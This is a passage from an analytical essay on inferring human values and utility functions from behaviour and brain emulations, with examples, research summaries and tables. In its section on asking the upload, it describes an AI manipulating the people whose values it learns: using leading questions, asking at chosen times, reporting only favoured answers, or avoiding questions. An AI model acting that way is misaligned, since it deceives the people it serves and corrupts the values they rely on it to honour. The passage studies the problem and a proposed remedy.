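People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some beliefs that they can't have learned from observation alone. These beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, are about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build some of these assumptions into a program. Their agents discount future rewards hyperbolically and walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. A naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café without foreseeing that it will stop at a donut shop on the way, while a sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. From an agent's path, the program calculates how probable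 each of many combinations of tastes, false beliefs, impatience and randomness is.

In one set of three walks, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that ignored temptation would imply that the agent preferred donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and a higher probability under the assumption that very random behaviour was less likely. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar walks by agents that had previously favoured the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it.

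The program can reach this conclusion because it defines the agent's preferences before any discounting, so impatience counts as a fault in the decision rule. Someone who thought impatience was part of what the agent valued could accept all the program's estimates and still say that the agent preferred donuts while standing outside the shop. The same applies to an upload that plans to write after dinner and then lies down. The model can estimate how impatient the upload is, but the model's designers have already decided that impatience is a mistake.

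In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the reward function behind new behaviour from many examples of behaviour paired with their reward functions. They don't have to write down a decision rule. The method works even when the behaviour is very poor, provided that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred the rewards about as accurately as the behaviour allowed. But to use this method on an upload, someone would need a set of tasks in which they already knew what the upload valued, so the normative assumptions would be in the training data.

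### How much a wrong decision rule matters

Researchers have only a rough idea of how people make decisions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect a completely accurate model of this process, because it would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They therefore study how wrong a model can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about rewards.

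Some errors in the model of an agent's behaviour do little harm. Schwarzer and colleagues report that an observer who makes the usual assumption that choices are noisy but sensible can still identify the best behaviour if the agent chooses the best action more often than any other. An upload that wanted to finish its paper but went to bed on most nights would not meet this condition. When an agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, however, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards.

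Observing more behaviour doesn't solve this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring can be explained as noisy maximisation of some reward. If the assumed decision rule is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward function, but not necessarily the agent's own. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that when demonstrators act on slightly mistaken rewards, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. An observer could therefore become more and more certain of a utility function that the upload doesn't have.

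More encouragingly, Rawat and Rust mention that some predictions may not depend on which of the remaining reward functions is correct. The two uploads with different reasons for going to bed, for example, would both stay up if the value of working tonight rose from 4 points to 20. Someone who only wanted to predict their behaviour might never need to know which upload had which reason, but an AI trying to give them more of what they valued would.

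### Stated preferences and Armstrong's programme

What the upload says it wants is also behaviour, just like its sleeping habits. It might tell us that it goes to bed too early and wishes it had finished the paper, but an upload that valued sleep and wanted to sound hard-working could say the same thing. To take the statement at face value, we have to assume that the upload is sincere and knows what it wants, and neither is always true of people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

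Armstrong later developed a programme for combining evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the designers supply the assumptions and the synthesis method, and the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences. The programme starts with basic preferences, which Armstrong defines in terms of a person's own mental models. For example, a person might imagine two evenings and find one better. The programme also collects higher-order preferences, then combines both kinds into one utility function. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies the procedure to a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete.

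An invented version of such a synthesis could work as follows. Suppose the voting upload's three preferences have different strengths:

- the paper over the friend: 3
- the friend over sleep: 2
- sleep over the paper: 2.5.

If the procedure breaks the cycle by dropping the weakest preference, it drops the preference for the friend over sleep and ranks sleep first, then the paper, then the friend. But suppose the upload also has a higher-order preference to give less weight to what it wants when tired. If applying this halves the strength of its preference for sleep over the paper, that preference becomes the weakest, so the procedure drops it and the paper comes first. If the strength falls by only a tenth, sleep stays first.

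The designers would have to decide how much influence a higher-order preference should have, and the upload may have no settled view about it, so Armstrong talks about synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. He also wants a guarantee that different reasonable choices at this stage would not lead to terrible outcomes. This is a more modest aim than finding the one function a person really has, and may be more achievable.

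### What a complete scan would add

In the 2014 debate, a critic asked how anyone could get a utility function from a complete brain scan and a perfect simulator. The critic wanted a method for constructing the function, not just a mathematical definition. Another participant thought that many methods were possible, that they would give different answers for the same brain, and that only someone who already knew what people value could tell which was right.

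The simulator on its own adds little, because it would show only what the upload would do in every situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows that. Any progress has to come from examining how the brain produces its behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can help, with an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat, but Bob is playing as though he has them. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money, and think she will because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

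If we could read the program Alice was following, we might be able to tell which goal she had. The program for winning money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The program for flattering Bob estimates the same chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. So a scan can provide information about goals that a single choice does not.

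A scan might also reveal false beliefs. An upload that wants to finish its paper might still go to bed early if it wrongly thinks the deadline has been postponed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem and treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour. If engineers found the part of the upload that represented the deadline, they could check what date it contained. They could also change the date in a copy and see whether the copy stayed up. If it still went to bed early, they could switch off its habits and repeat the test.

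All this depends on knowing what the parts of the brain represent. Alice's program is easy to read because its variables have names like "board" and "chance of winning". Neurons have no labels, so engineers would have to work out what each pattern of activity meant. Suppose they found one number for sleep, another for the paper, and a step that always chose the option with the lower number. The upload might be choosing the option it valued less, or the numbers might represent how much it wanted to avoid each option. To find out, the engineers would have to trace where the numbers came from and what else they affected.

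### Where the values end and the mistakes begin

Now suppose the engineers have solved that problem and understand the whole calculation. On a late night, the upload's planning system gives the paper 10 points and sleep 7. A signal for tiredness then adds 5 points to sleep, making its total 12, and the upload goes to bed. There are at least two ways to describe this:

| | Value of the paper | Value of sleep | Decision rule |
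|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness as a bias | 10 | 7 | Add 5 to sleep when tired, then choose the higher total |
| Tiredness as a value | 10 | 12 | Choose the higher value |

Both descriptions refer to the same calculation and give the same predictions for every experiment. For example, both imply that the upload would stay up if the engineers switched off the tiredness signal. Switching it off would remove a bias under one description and change what the upload valued under the other. No measurement of the upload's neurons could show which description was correct, because the two differ only in where they divide values from decision rule.

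One reader of Armstrong's work concluded from cases like this that people have preferences only relative to some way of modelling them. On this view, once we have chosen a model, there are no further "actual preferences" to check it against, and the best we can do is model people as they want to be modelled.

This conclusion may be too strong for some cases. If a damaged sensor produced the tiredness signal while the upload was rested, most people and the upload itself would call the signal an error, because it would misrepresent something we can measure independently. But when the signal is accurate, there is no similar fact about how much tiredness should count.

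### Asking the upload

An AI might not need to summarise the upload in a utility function, because it could keep the emulation running and ask it what to do whenever it was unsure. Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a related plan, in which an AI observes what a person says and does, infers what they want, and perhaps asks clarifying questions as it works. With an upload, the AI could ask far more questions, and a copy could answer them without interrupting anyone else. The upload could also say that it couldn't compare two options or needed more time to think, whereas a utility function always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equally.

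The answers would still depend on which copy the AI asked. A copy from nine in the morning might tell it to finish the paper, and one from eleven at night to turn off the light. The AI could ask both, in several wordings, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers. If it asked the voting upload to compare two evenings at a time, it would get the same cycle as before.

The AI might also have a reason to influence the answers. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers an AI that learns its values by asking questions but already has some values of its own. Such an AI could question people when they were tired, use leading questions or choose whom to ask. With an upload, it could try thousands of wordings on separate copies and report only the answer it preferred.

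The AI might even avoid asking. Suppose it thinks the upload is equally likely to value the paper or sleep, and it has time to provide either one unit of progress on the paper or three units of sleep. It predicts that the upload would say it wanted the paper. If the AI asks, it will then value only the paper and produce one unit. If it doesn't ask, it can keep giving both possibilities equal weight, provide three units of sleep and expect a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is better by its own standard.

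Armstrong's solution is to require that the AI never expect asking, or not asking, to shift its beliefs about the right values in a particular direction. If it can predict that the upload will choose the paper, it must already believe that the paper is what counts. This removes the reward for avoiding the question. The designers must still decide how the AI should interpret an answer, including whether "I'd rather sleep" at eleven at night reflects the upload's values or just tiredness.

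## What is lost when a mind is described by its functions

An AI that keeps an upload running can ask it at any time what it wants, but if the AI has only the upload's utility function, it must rely on utilities that someone calculated earlier, and the upload may have changed since. Other descriptions fall between these two in detail. Each coarser description leaves something out, which may or may not matter for predicting what the upload will do or for judging how well its life is going.

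### Four descriptions of one person

| Description | What it contains | What it drops from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Physical emulation | The state of each neuron, synapse and relevant chemical, and the rules by which they change | – |
| Functional organisation | What affects each part, and what each part affects | Physical detail that makes no difference to these roles |
| Input–output table | The upload's response to every possible sequence of inputs | Everything between input and response, including memories and drives |
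| Utility function | A number for each outcome | Hesitation, mistakes, and the way experience changes responses |

Like the history-based utility function, the input–output table needs an entry for every situation the upload could meet. Nobody could write it out, but it would contain everything an observer could learn about the upload from outside.

A coarser description can replace a finer one safely if the missing detail never affects what remains. In the notation for emulation, f takes a brain's state x and its input I to its next state. Let s(x) be a summary that keeps only some features of x. The summary can predict its own future if there is a rule F such that

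s(f(I, x)) = F(I, s(x))

for every state and input. In words, running the brain and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then updating the summary. Suppose the summary records how neurons connect and which are firing, but not the level of a hormone that affects which ones fire next. Two brains could then have the same summary now and different summaries a moment later, so no rule F exists. The summary must also determine what the upload does.

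### What a utility function leaves out

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder made three complaints about theories that explain decisions by utilities. As *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* quotes him, such theories

- don't account for the motivations that give an outcome its utility at a given time
- treat utilities as static, and can't properly explain how and why they change
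- have no serious account of deliberation, with its wavering and distress, or of how the time people spend deliberating relates to what they choose.

All three complaints apply to the upload that adds its drives' scores and gives an evening with the friend a total of 16. The total doesn't show that 10 points come from the social drive and 6 from the work drive, how far it would fall after a quarrel, or that the upload took an hour to decide. Van Gelder noticed that his complaints all concern time. Decision field theory, with its shifting attention and running total, was partly an answer to the third.

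If utilities depended on the upload's state, so that the friend was worth 16 on a normal day and 9 after a quarrel, they would fit the upload's choices better. But to predict tomorrow's utilities, we would need a rule for how that state changes overnight, and such a rule belongs to the functional description that the utility function was meant to replace.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) accepts that economists gain a lot by ignoring the reasons for people's preferences, since they can then build models from choices alone. But he thinks leaving out those reasons makes preferences a poor definition of values, because they don't show how someone would form new values when circumstances change.

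His example is from American law, which traditionally gave a landowner control of everything above his land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, a flight across the country could expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change seems sensible because landowners lost very little and everyone gained a new way to travel. But if we knew only that people had preferred unlimited ownership, we would have no grounds for making an exception.

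Landowners may have had deeper preferences all along, such as for quiet and the use of their fields, that already settled the matter. But records of land disputes from before aeroplanes might not show which of these preferences mattered most.

Sotala suggests, as a preliminary definition, that values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has been rewarded, and that these concepts carry good or bad feelings. Someone who has enjoyed dinners and card games with friends might then value a choir before ever singing in one, because it falls under the same concept. This definition has an advantage over a list of past preferences because it gives new situations some initial value.

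### Two uploads that choose alike

Two uploads can make the same choices today but store different scores. The three-drive upload stores nine scores, one for each drive on each evening, and adds the three scores for each evening. The one-goal upload stores only the totals, which are 14 for the paper, 16 for the friend and 14 for sleep, and gives 0 to anything else. Both will see the friend tonight, and they agree about every gamble on the three evenings.

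A neighbour takes both uploads to a choir. The three-drive upload scores the evening 0 for work, 9 for social contact and 8 for rest, a total of 17, so it joins the choir. The one-goal upload has no specific value for choirs, so it uses its default of 0 and goes back to its friend.

Next, a fault deletes the social drive. This lowers the three-drive upload's totals for the friend, sleep and the choir together. The totals are now 14 for the paper, 6 for the friend, 10 for sleep and 8 for the choir, so it stays in and writes. The one-goal upload has no social drive. A fault could delete its number for the friend, but its number for sleep would not change.

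Suppose instead that no fault occurs, and an engineer offers to freeze both uploads' values at the original three totals, with 0 for everything else. The three-drive upload would lose a point every evening by giving up the choir for the friend, so it refuses. The edit wouldn't change the one-goal upload, so it has no reason to object.

| | Three-drive upload | One-goal upload |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Sees the friend | Sees the friend |
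| After trying the choir | Joins the choir | Sees the friend |
| If the social drive fails | Finishes the paper | Sees the friend |
| If offered a freeze | Refuses | Has no objection |

The designers of the one-goal upload could improve the imitation by adding a rule that gives the choir 17, and more rules for every other experience it might have. If they anticipated everything, the two uploads would have the same input–output table and would respond alike to any new evening or offer. But the fault would still make them behave differently, because it acts on their internal parts, which differ, and not through their inputs. To predict the effects of injuries and edits, we need to know how the upload works internally.

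### Wanting and liking

Other differences matter for an upload's welfare even if they never affect its choices. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished wanting (close to appetite or craving) from liking (close to finding something pleasant). The two depend on distinct brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without the other.

Two uploads might both spend an hour on their phones every night. One enjoys it, while the other feels a strong pull towards the phone but gets almost no pleasure from it. A utility function fitted to how they spend their evenings would be the same for both. But an AI trying to help them might offer the first a better phone and the second a way to break the habit. An input–output table would contain some evidence of the difference, because it would include what each upload says when a friend asks whether it is having a good time.

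Sotala suspects that the values that matter most to people involve liking, and that wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a conjecture that needs further investigation. Liking is probably not the whole of welfare, since people can care a great deal about finishing a paper they don't enjoy writing.

Some details don't matter for prediction or welfare. If the three-drive upload added its scores in a different order, or stored them in a different part of memory, it would make the same choices and enjoy them as much.

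### Is a wiring diagram enough?

The cheapest way to make an upload would be to copy only the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that such a copy would probably leave out much of what moves a person to act.

Mandelbaum's main evidence concerns neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons work. They can make a neuron that fires steadily start firing in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. They act on every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*. Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol also affect behaviour, and they don't appear in a connectome, the map of a brain's connections, either. He quotes two supporters of connectome research who accept that drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. So two people with identical connectomes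 could want very different things at a given moment.

Mandelbaum concludes that either consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, or the functions that matter occur below the level of whole neurons. The second option allows uploading in principle but makes it much harder, because functions at lower levels require more measurement. Mandelbaum thinks uploading would be unfeasible for a very long time if it required copying every molecule.

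This is a strong argument against copying only the wiring, but an emulation could include more than the wiring without copying every molecule. For example, it could track the concentration of dopamine in each small region of the brain. Whether that would be enough is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between dopamine and some lesser-known peptide.

### Hunger and tiredness without a body

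Many of the chemical signals that affect motives start outside the brain. Rats usually avoid very salty food, but in an experiment that Sotala cites, rats that were short of salt began to want it before they had tasted it while deficient. An emulated rat with a perfect copy of the wiring but no variable for the body's salt level would keep avoiding it.

An upload without a body has no falling blood sugar and no tired muscles. Engineers would have to decide what signals its brain receives instead, and in doing so they would partly decide what it wants. Suppose tiredness multiplies the three-drive upload's rest scores by t:

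| Tiredness | A: finish the paper | B: see a friend | C: sleep | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 10 | 16 | 4 | Friend |
| t = 1 | 14 | 16 | 14 | Friend |
| t = 2 | 18 | 16 | 24 | Sleep |

The living person goes to bed whenever t rises above 1.2. If the engineers fix t at 0, the upload will never choose sleep over its friend, and if they fix t at 2, the upload will go to bed every night. They could do either without changing any connections or any of the nine original scores.

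To keep the original pattern, the engineers could simulate a body in enough detail to make tiredness, t, rise during the day and fall overnight. They might instead remove tiredness as a defect that nobody would miss, but this would affect more than sleep. When t falls from 1 to 0, the friend's lead over the paper grows from 2 points to 6 because the rest drive no longer adds points to the paper.

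### Testing whether a copy is faithful

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that uploading will work and ask how people should choose the level of detail. More detail usually makes an emulation more faithful and more expensive. For instance, a computer simulates a brain in small time steps, and halving the step length typically doubles the computing required. But if the steps are too long, the simulated neurons fire in unison when the real ones would not. Errors in the scan also matter, since a missed synapse could damage a memory.

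They propose a wide range of tests. Some compare the firing patterns of the emulated neurons with those of real ones. Others are standard psychological tests of attention, planning, memory and language, along with questions about the person's past. The upload should perform as the original person would, so the upload of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. They think even a comprehensive set of tests would be "necessary, but not sufficient", and that different people will reasonably accept different compromises between cost and accuracy.

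Most of these tests measure skills. An upload could solve every puzzle as quickly as the original and still have lost interest in its friends. To test its motives, we would also want a record of how the original spent free evenings when rested, when exhausted, and perhaps when hungry. Linssen and Koene add that needs, desires and goals may shift simply because the person has left a biological body. They suggest running the first tests straight after uploading, so that the results mostly reflect faults in the copy.

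Mistakes of this kind might affect some people more than others. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations of different quality, and warn that the cheaper ones could make their owners prone to mental disorders, including new kinds of disorder. A cheap emulation that simulates neuromodulators crudely might change what its owner cared about, and the owner might not notice.

### What researchers had emulated by 2026

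In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it worked. The brain model had about 140,000 simplified neurons and roughly 50 million connections, based on a map of a real fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the software updated the brain model with what the virtual fly sensed and read off the activity of a few neurons that would normally carry commands to the body. Those neurons could make the fly groom or turn left, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved its legs.

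The company acknowledges that the virtual fly largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state, which include most of what matters for motivation. The virtual fly has a feeding response, but little that corresponds to the appetite that makes a real fly respond differently to sugar when it is hungry.

Critics doubted that the video showed even the brain model working. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a simple script that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects to judging an emulation by its performance at all. The foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, argues that we can't tell an emulation from a lookup table without checking whether its internal activity matches a living fly's.

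Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. In their preprint *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. Reviewers for *eLife* agreed with the point but found the experiment less conclusive than it looked. Worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might actually help the fly walk, and the researchers hadn't checked whether a randomly connected network would do as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

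According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, scientists mapped the worm's wiring in 1986 but still can't emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute, takes this as evidence that wiring alone isn't enough, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. The article gives an estimate of another 10 to 15 years to map a mouse's brain.

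Data on neuromodulators is especially scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can track them only sparsely and that most models leave them out. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Datasets that combine activity and wiring from the same individual are rare, though Google Research has released a preliminary one for a larval zebrafish. Engineers can therefore copy a brain's wiring better than the neuromodulators and neural activity that differ most between a hungry animal and a full one.

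### The functionalist's reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whatever the system is made of. They can accept all that Mandelbaum reports about serotonin and reply that it shows only that some functional descriptions are too coarse. Chalmers already allows for this, since his functional isomorph copies non-neural and subneural components wherever they are relevant. A description that predicted every response, including how the upload would change its mind after trying a choir or losing a drive, would include every motive that made any difference, and it is hard to see what a motive would be if it could never affect anything.

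This argument defends functional organisation as a description of a mind, but it doesn't defend the two coarser descriptions, an input–output table and a utility function. The table omits what happens when a drive fails, and a utility function for three evenings omits the choir.

Mandelbaum also objects that desire and motivation seem to involve feeling a certain way, so if feelings depend on biology, an upload may have no desires. He suggests that it would then do nothing on its own. That could be true of an upload that copied only the wiring, but a functional isomorph would, by definition, still phone its friend whenever the original would have. If biology is essential to feeling, the isomorph would not experience missing the friend or enjoying the call. We could predict its behavior perfectly, even though nothing would be pleasant or unpleasant for it.

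Chalmers argues that consciousness would probably survive uploading. He imagines replacing a brain's components one at a time with computer parts that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, so if consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly when somebody replaced one tiny part, or fade gradually while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers considers both implausible. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can still accept the strange idea that it would fade gradually. No behavioural test could prove them wrong, because both sides expect the upload to behave in the same way.

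## Do people resolve their conflicts when they reflect, and what would uploading change?

By assumption, an upload would decide as the original person did, whether or not it was conscious, so the best evidence about how it would handle its inner conflicts comes from living people. Researchers have shown people their inconsistent choices and let them choose again, tracked people's values over the years, and asked people which of their traits they would change. None of these people could edit their brains, so any account of what uploading would change is conjecture.

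### Savage changes his mind

The statistician Leonard Savage helped found modern expected utility theory. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais gave him choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. After thinking it over, Savage decided that he had made a mistake in his answers.

His reasoning is easiest to follow if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prizes in Allais's two problems.

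| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Problem 1, risky option | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Problem 2, smaller prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Problem 2, larger prize | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so Savage thought they should make no difference. The other eleven tickets offer the same choice in both problems. Someone who takes the safe option in problem 1 should therefore take the smaller prize in problem 2, and Savage changed his second answer accordingly. But Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably care that the safe option guarantees a large prize, and tickets 12 to 100 are part of that guarantee.

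Savage found an inconsistency in his preferences and removed it, as Omohundro expects a self-improving agent to do. But he was not a typical case, because the axiom he had violated was his own.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems. Participants who had broken Savage's principle then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument like Allais's. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small, and no money was at stake.

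A recent replication at the University of Osnabrück had 147 participants and paid them according to their choices. At first, 60 of them violated the principle. After reading the argument against their own choices, 32 of those 60 switched to obeying the principle, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, which left 61 violators.

Altogether, 44 per cent of participants changed sides after reading one short argument. An agent with reflectively stable preferences about these gambles would have kept its answers, since neither argument contained new information about the prizes. Many participants may not have had a settled view for the arguments to reveal.

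### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people what they thought of the axioms before showing them any conflict. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. For instance, if someone accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would determine that A was chosen over C. These decisions could affect their pay, so they had a reason to reject rules they disagreed with.

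They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which the researchers had selected because they tend to produce violations. Finally, the computer showed them every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The experiment covered transitivity, independence and four other rules:

- Irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the others is missing.
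- Dominance: you choose a lottery that gives you a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- Branch independence: if two gambles have a part in common, replacing that part in both of them doesn't reverse your choice.
- Consistency: you make the same choice when the same pair comes up again.

The table shows the percentage of participants who accepted each rule, and what happened to the conflicts among those who accepted a rule and then broke it.

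| Rule | Accepted the rule | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | 90 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | 83 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | 85 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| All six | about 85 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or made new choices that still broke the rule.

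People who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not accepted it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But when people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, as Savage thought his own violation was.

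However, people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. A reflectively stable agent that wanted its choices to obey the rule would have resolved them all. Some participants may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged them $1 for turning down a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. An upload could avoid fatigue by starting each decision from the same rested state.

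Completeness was not one of the six rules, and participants had to pick a lottery every time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether people would fill gaps in their preferences, which is what Wentworth and Thornley disagree about.

### Endorsement or obedience?

Someone who revises a choice to fit a rule may agree with the rule, or may be doing what the experimenter seems to want. To tell these apart, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about 10 per cent of participants accepted such rules, so people were not simply agreeing to everything. But when those who had accepted an opposite rule broke it, they changed their choices to fit it 20 per cent of the time. They probably did not all do so because they found the rule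 wise, so part of the 47 per cent figure for the sensible rules may also reflect obedience or a wish to be consistent.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found clear evidence for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, that people were more willing to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own follow-up study with 500 people online had already suggested that there was no such difference for independence. Participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite.

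Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had accepted and broken the rule removed 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms that people treat the rule differently from its opposite, but the effect was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Online participants may have paid less attention, since 51 per cent accepted the opposite rule.

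These results don't show that people reject the other four rules. Only 5 per cent of the laboratory participants accepted the opposite of consistency, so there were very few cases to compare. Independence and dominance also involve more complicated gambles, and people may not have understood why their choices broke these rules. Bayle and colleagues suggest this explanation, but also that people who violate independence may be rejecting it. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

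The evidence about transitivity is also less relevant to the voting upload than it seems. Bayle and colleagues point out that one option was clearly better than the others in two of the transitivity tests, so violations were probably careless mistakes. People readily correct such mistakes, but the voting upload's cycle is not one, and it would remain however carefully the upload checked its answers.

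Better reasoning may not lead people to the axioms either. In the 500-person study, participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning revised their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average revised their choices in 27 per cent and gave up the rule in 30 per cent. This is only a correlation, but it offers little support for the idea that a SuperReasoner would settle on independence.

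Researchers can also avoid mentioning a rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) break decisions down until an inconsistency is obvious, then show people their conflicting choices and let them reconsider. This puts less pressure on participants to obey a principle, though they can still see that the researcher has noticed a conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the two main approaches, presenting abstract rules and arguing about particular choices, both involve some "education" or "preaching".

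With an upload, a psychologist could study this much more directly. She could save its state just after it had made inconsistent choices, start many copies, and divide them into three groups. One group would see independence, another would see its opposite, and the third would get the same amount of time to think without seeing any rule. If the first two groups revised their choices to fit the rule they saw, that would be good evidence of obedience. If most copies in all three groups ended up with the same choices, the upload would probably have found the answer by its own standards.

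### Values over a lifetime

A person could have consistent preferences today and different ones in ten years. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) surveyed the same group of nearly 4,000 New Zealanders repeatedly over three years and found that how strongly people held each value, compared with the rest of the group, was fairly stable. Someone who cared more than most about tradition at the start usually still did at the end. But this could be true even if everybody's values changed, as long as they changed in much the same way.

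*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People consistently predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

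One reason to be cautious about this result is that the main comparison is between different people. Another is that those looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The study may also have understated how much change people expected. Suppose a woman expects the importance she gives to tradition to move by two points over the next decade, but has no idea in which direction. Her best single guess is her present score, so if the researchers measure predicted change by comparing that guess with her current score, she appears to expect no change.

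If people underestimate how much they will change, they differ from Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which foresees how an edit would change it. People who expect to stay much the same have little reason to protect their values, so their values could drift without their agreement. To find out whether they would approve, we would need to ask whether they would stop the change if they could.

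In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals would similarly welcome a better memory, which would help it achieve those goals, and be wary of edits to what it cared about.

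But participants' reluctance depended on how the drug was advertised. When the slogan presented it as enabling people to be who they really were, rather than as making them more than that, participants were no longer less interested in changing fundamental traits than other traits. Gandhi would refuse his pill under either slogan. Perhaps participants took the slogan as evidence that the drug would leave their true selves alone, but then they would have been relying on the advertiser to tell them what their true selves were.

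### Running for centuries and going back

An upload could run for far longer than any human life, and no psychological study can show how that would affect its motives. A simple model illustrates why even good evidence about ordinary lives might not be enough to predict this.

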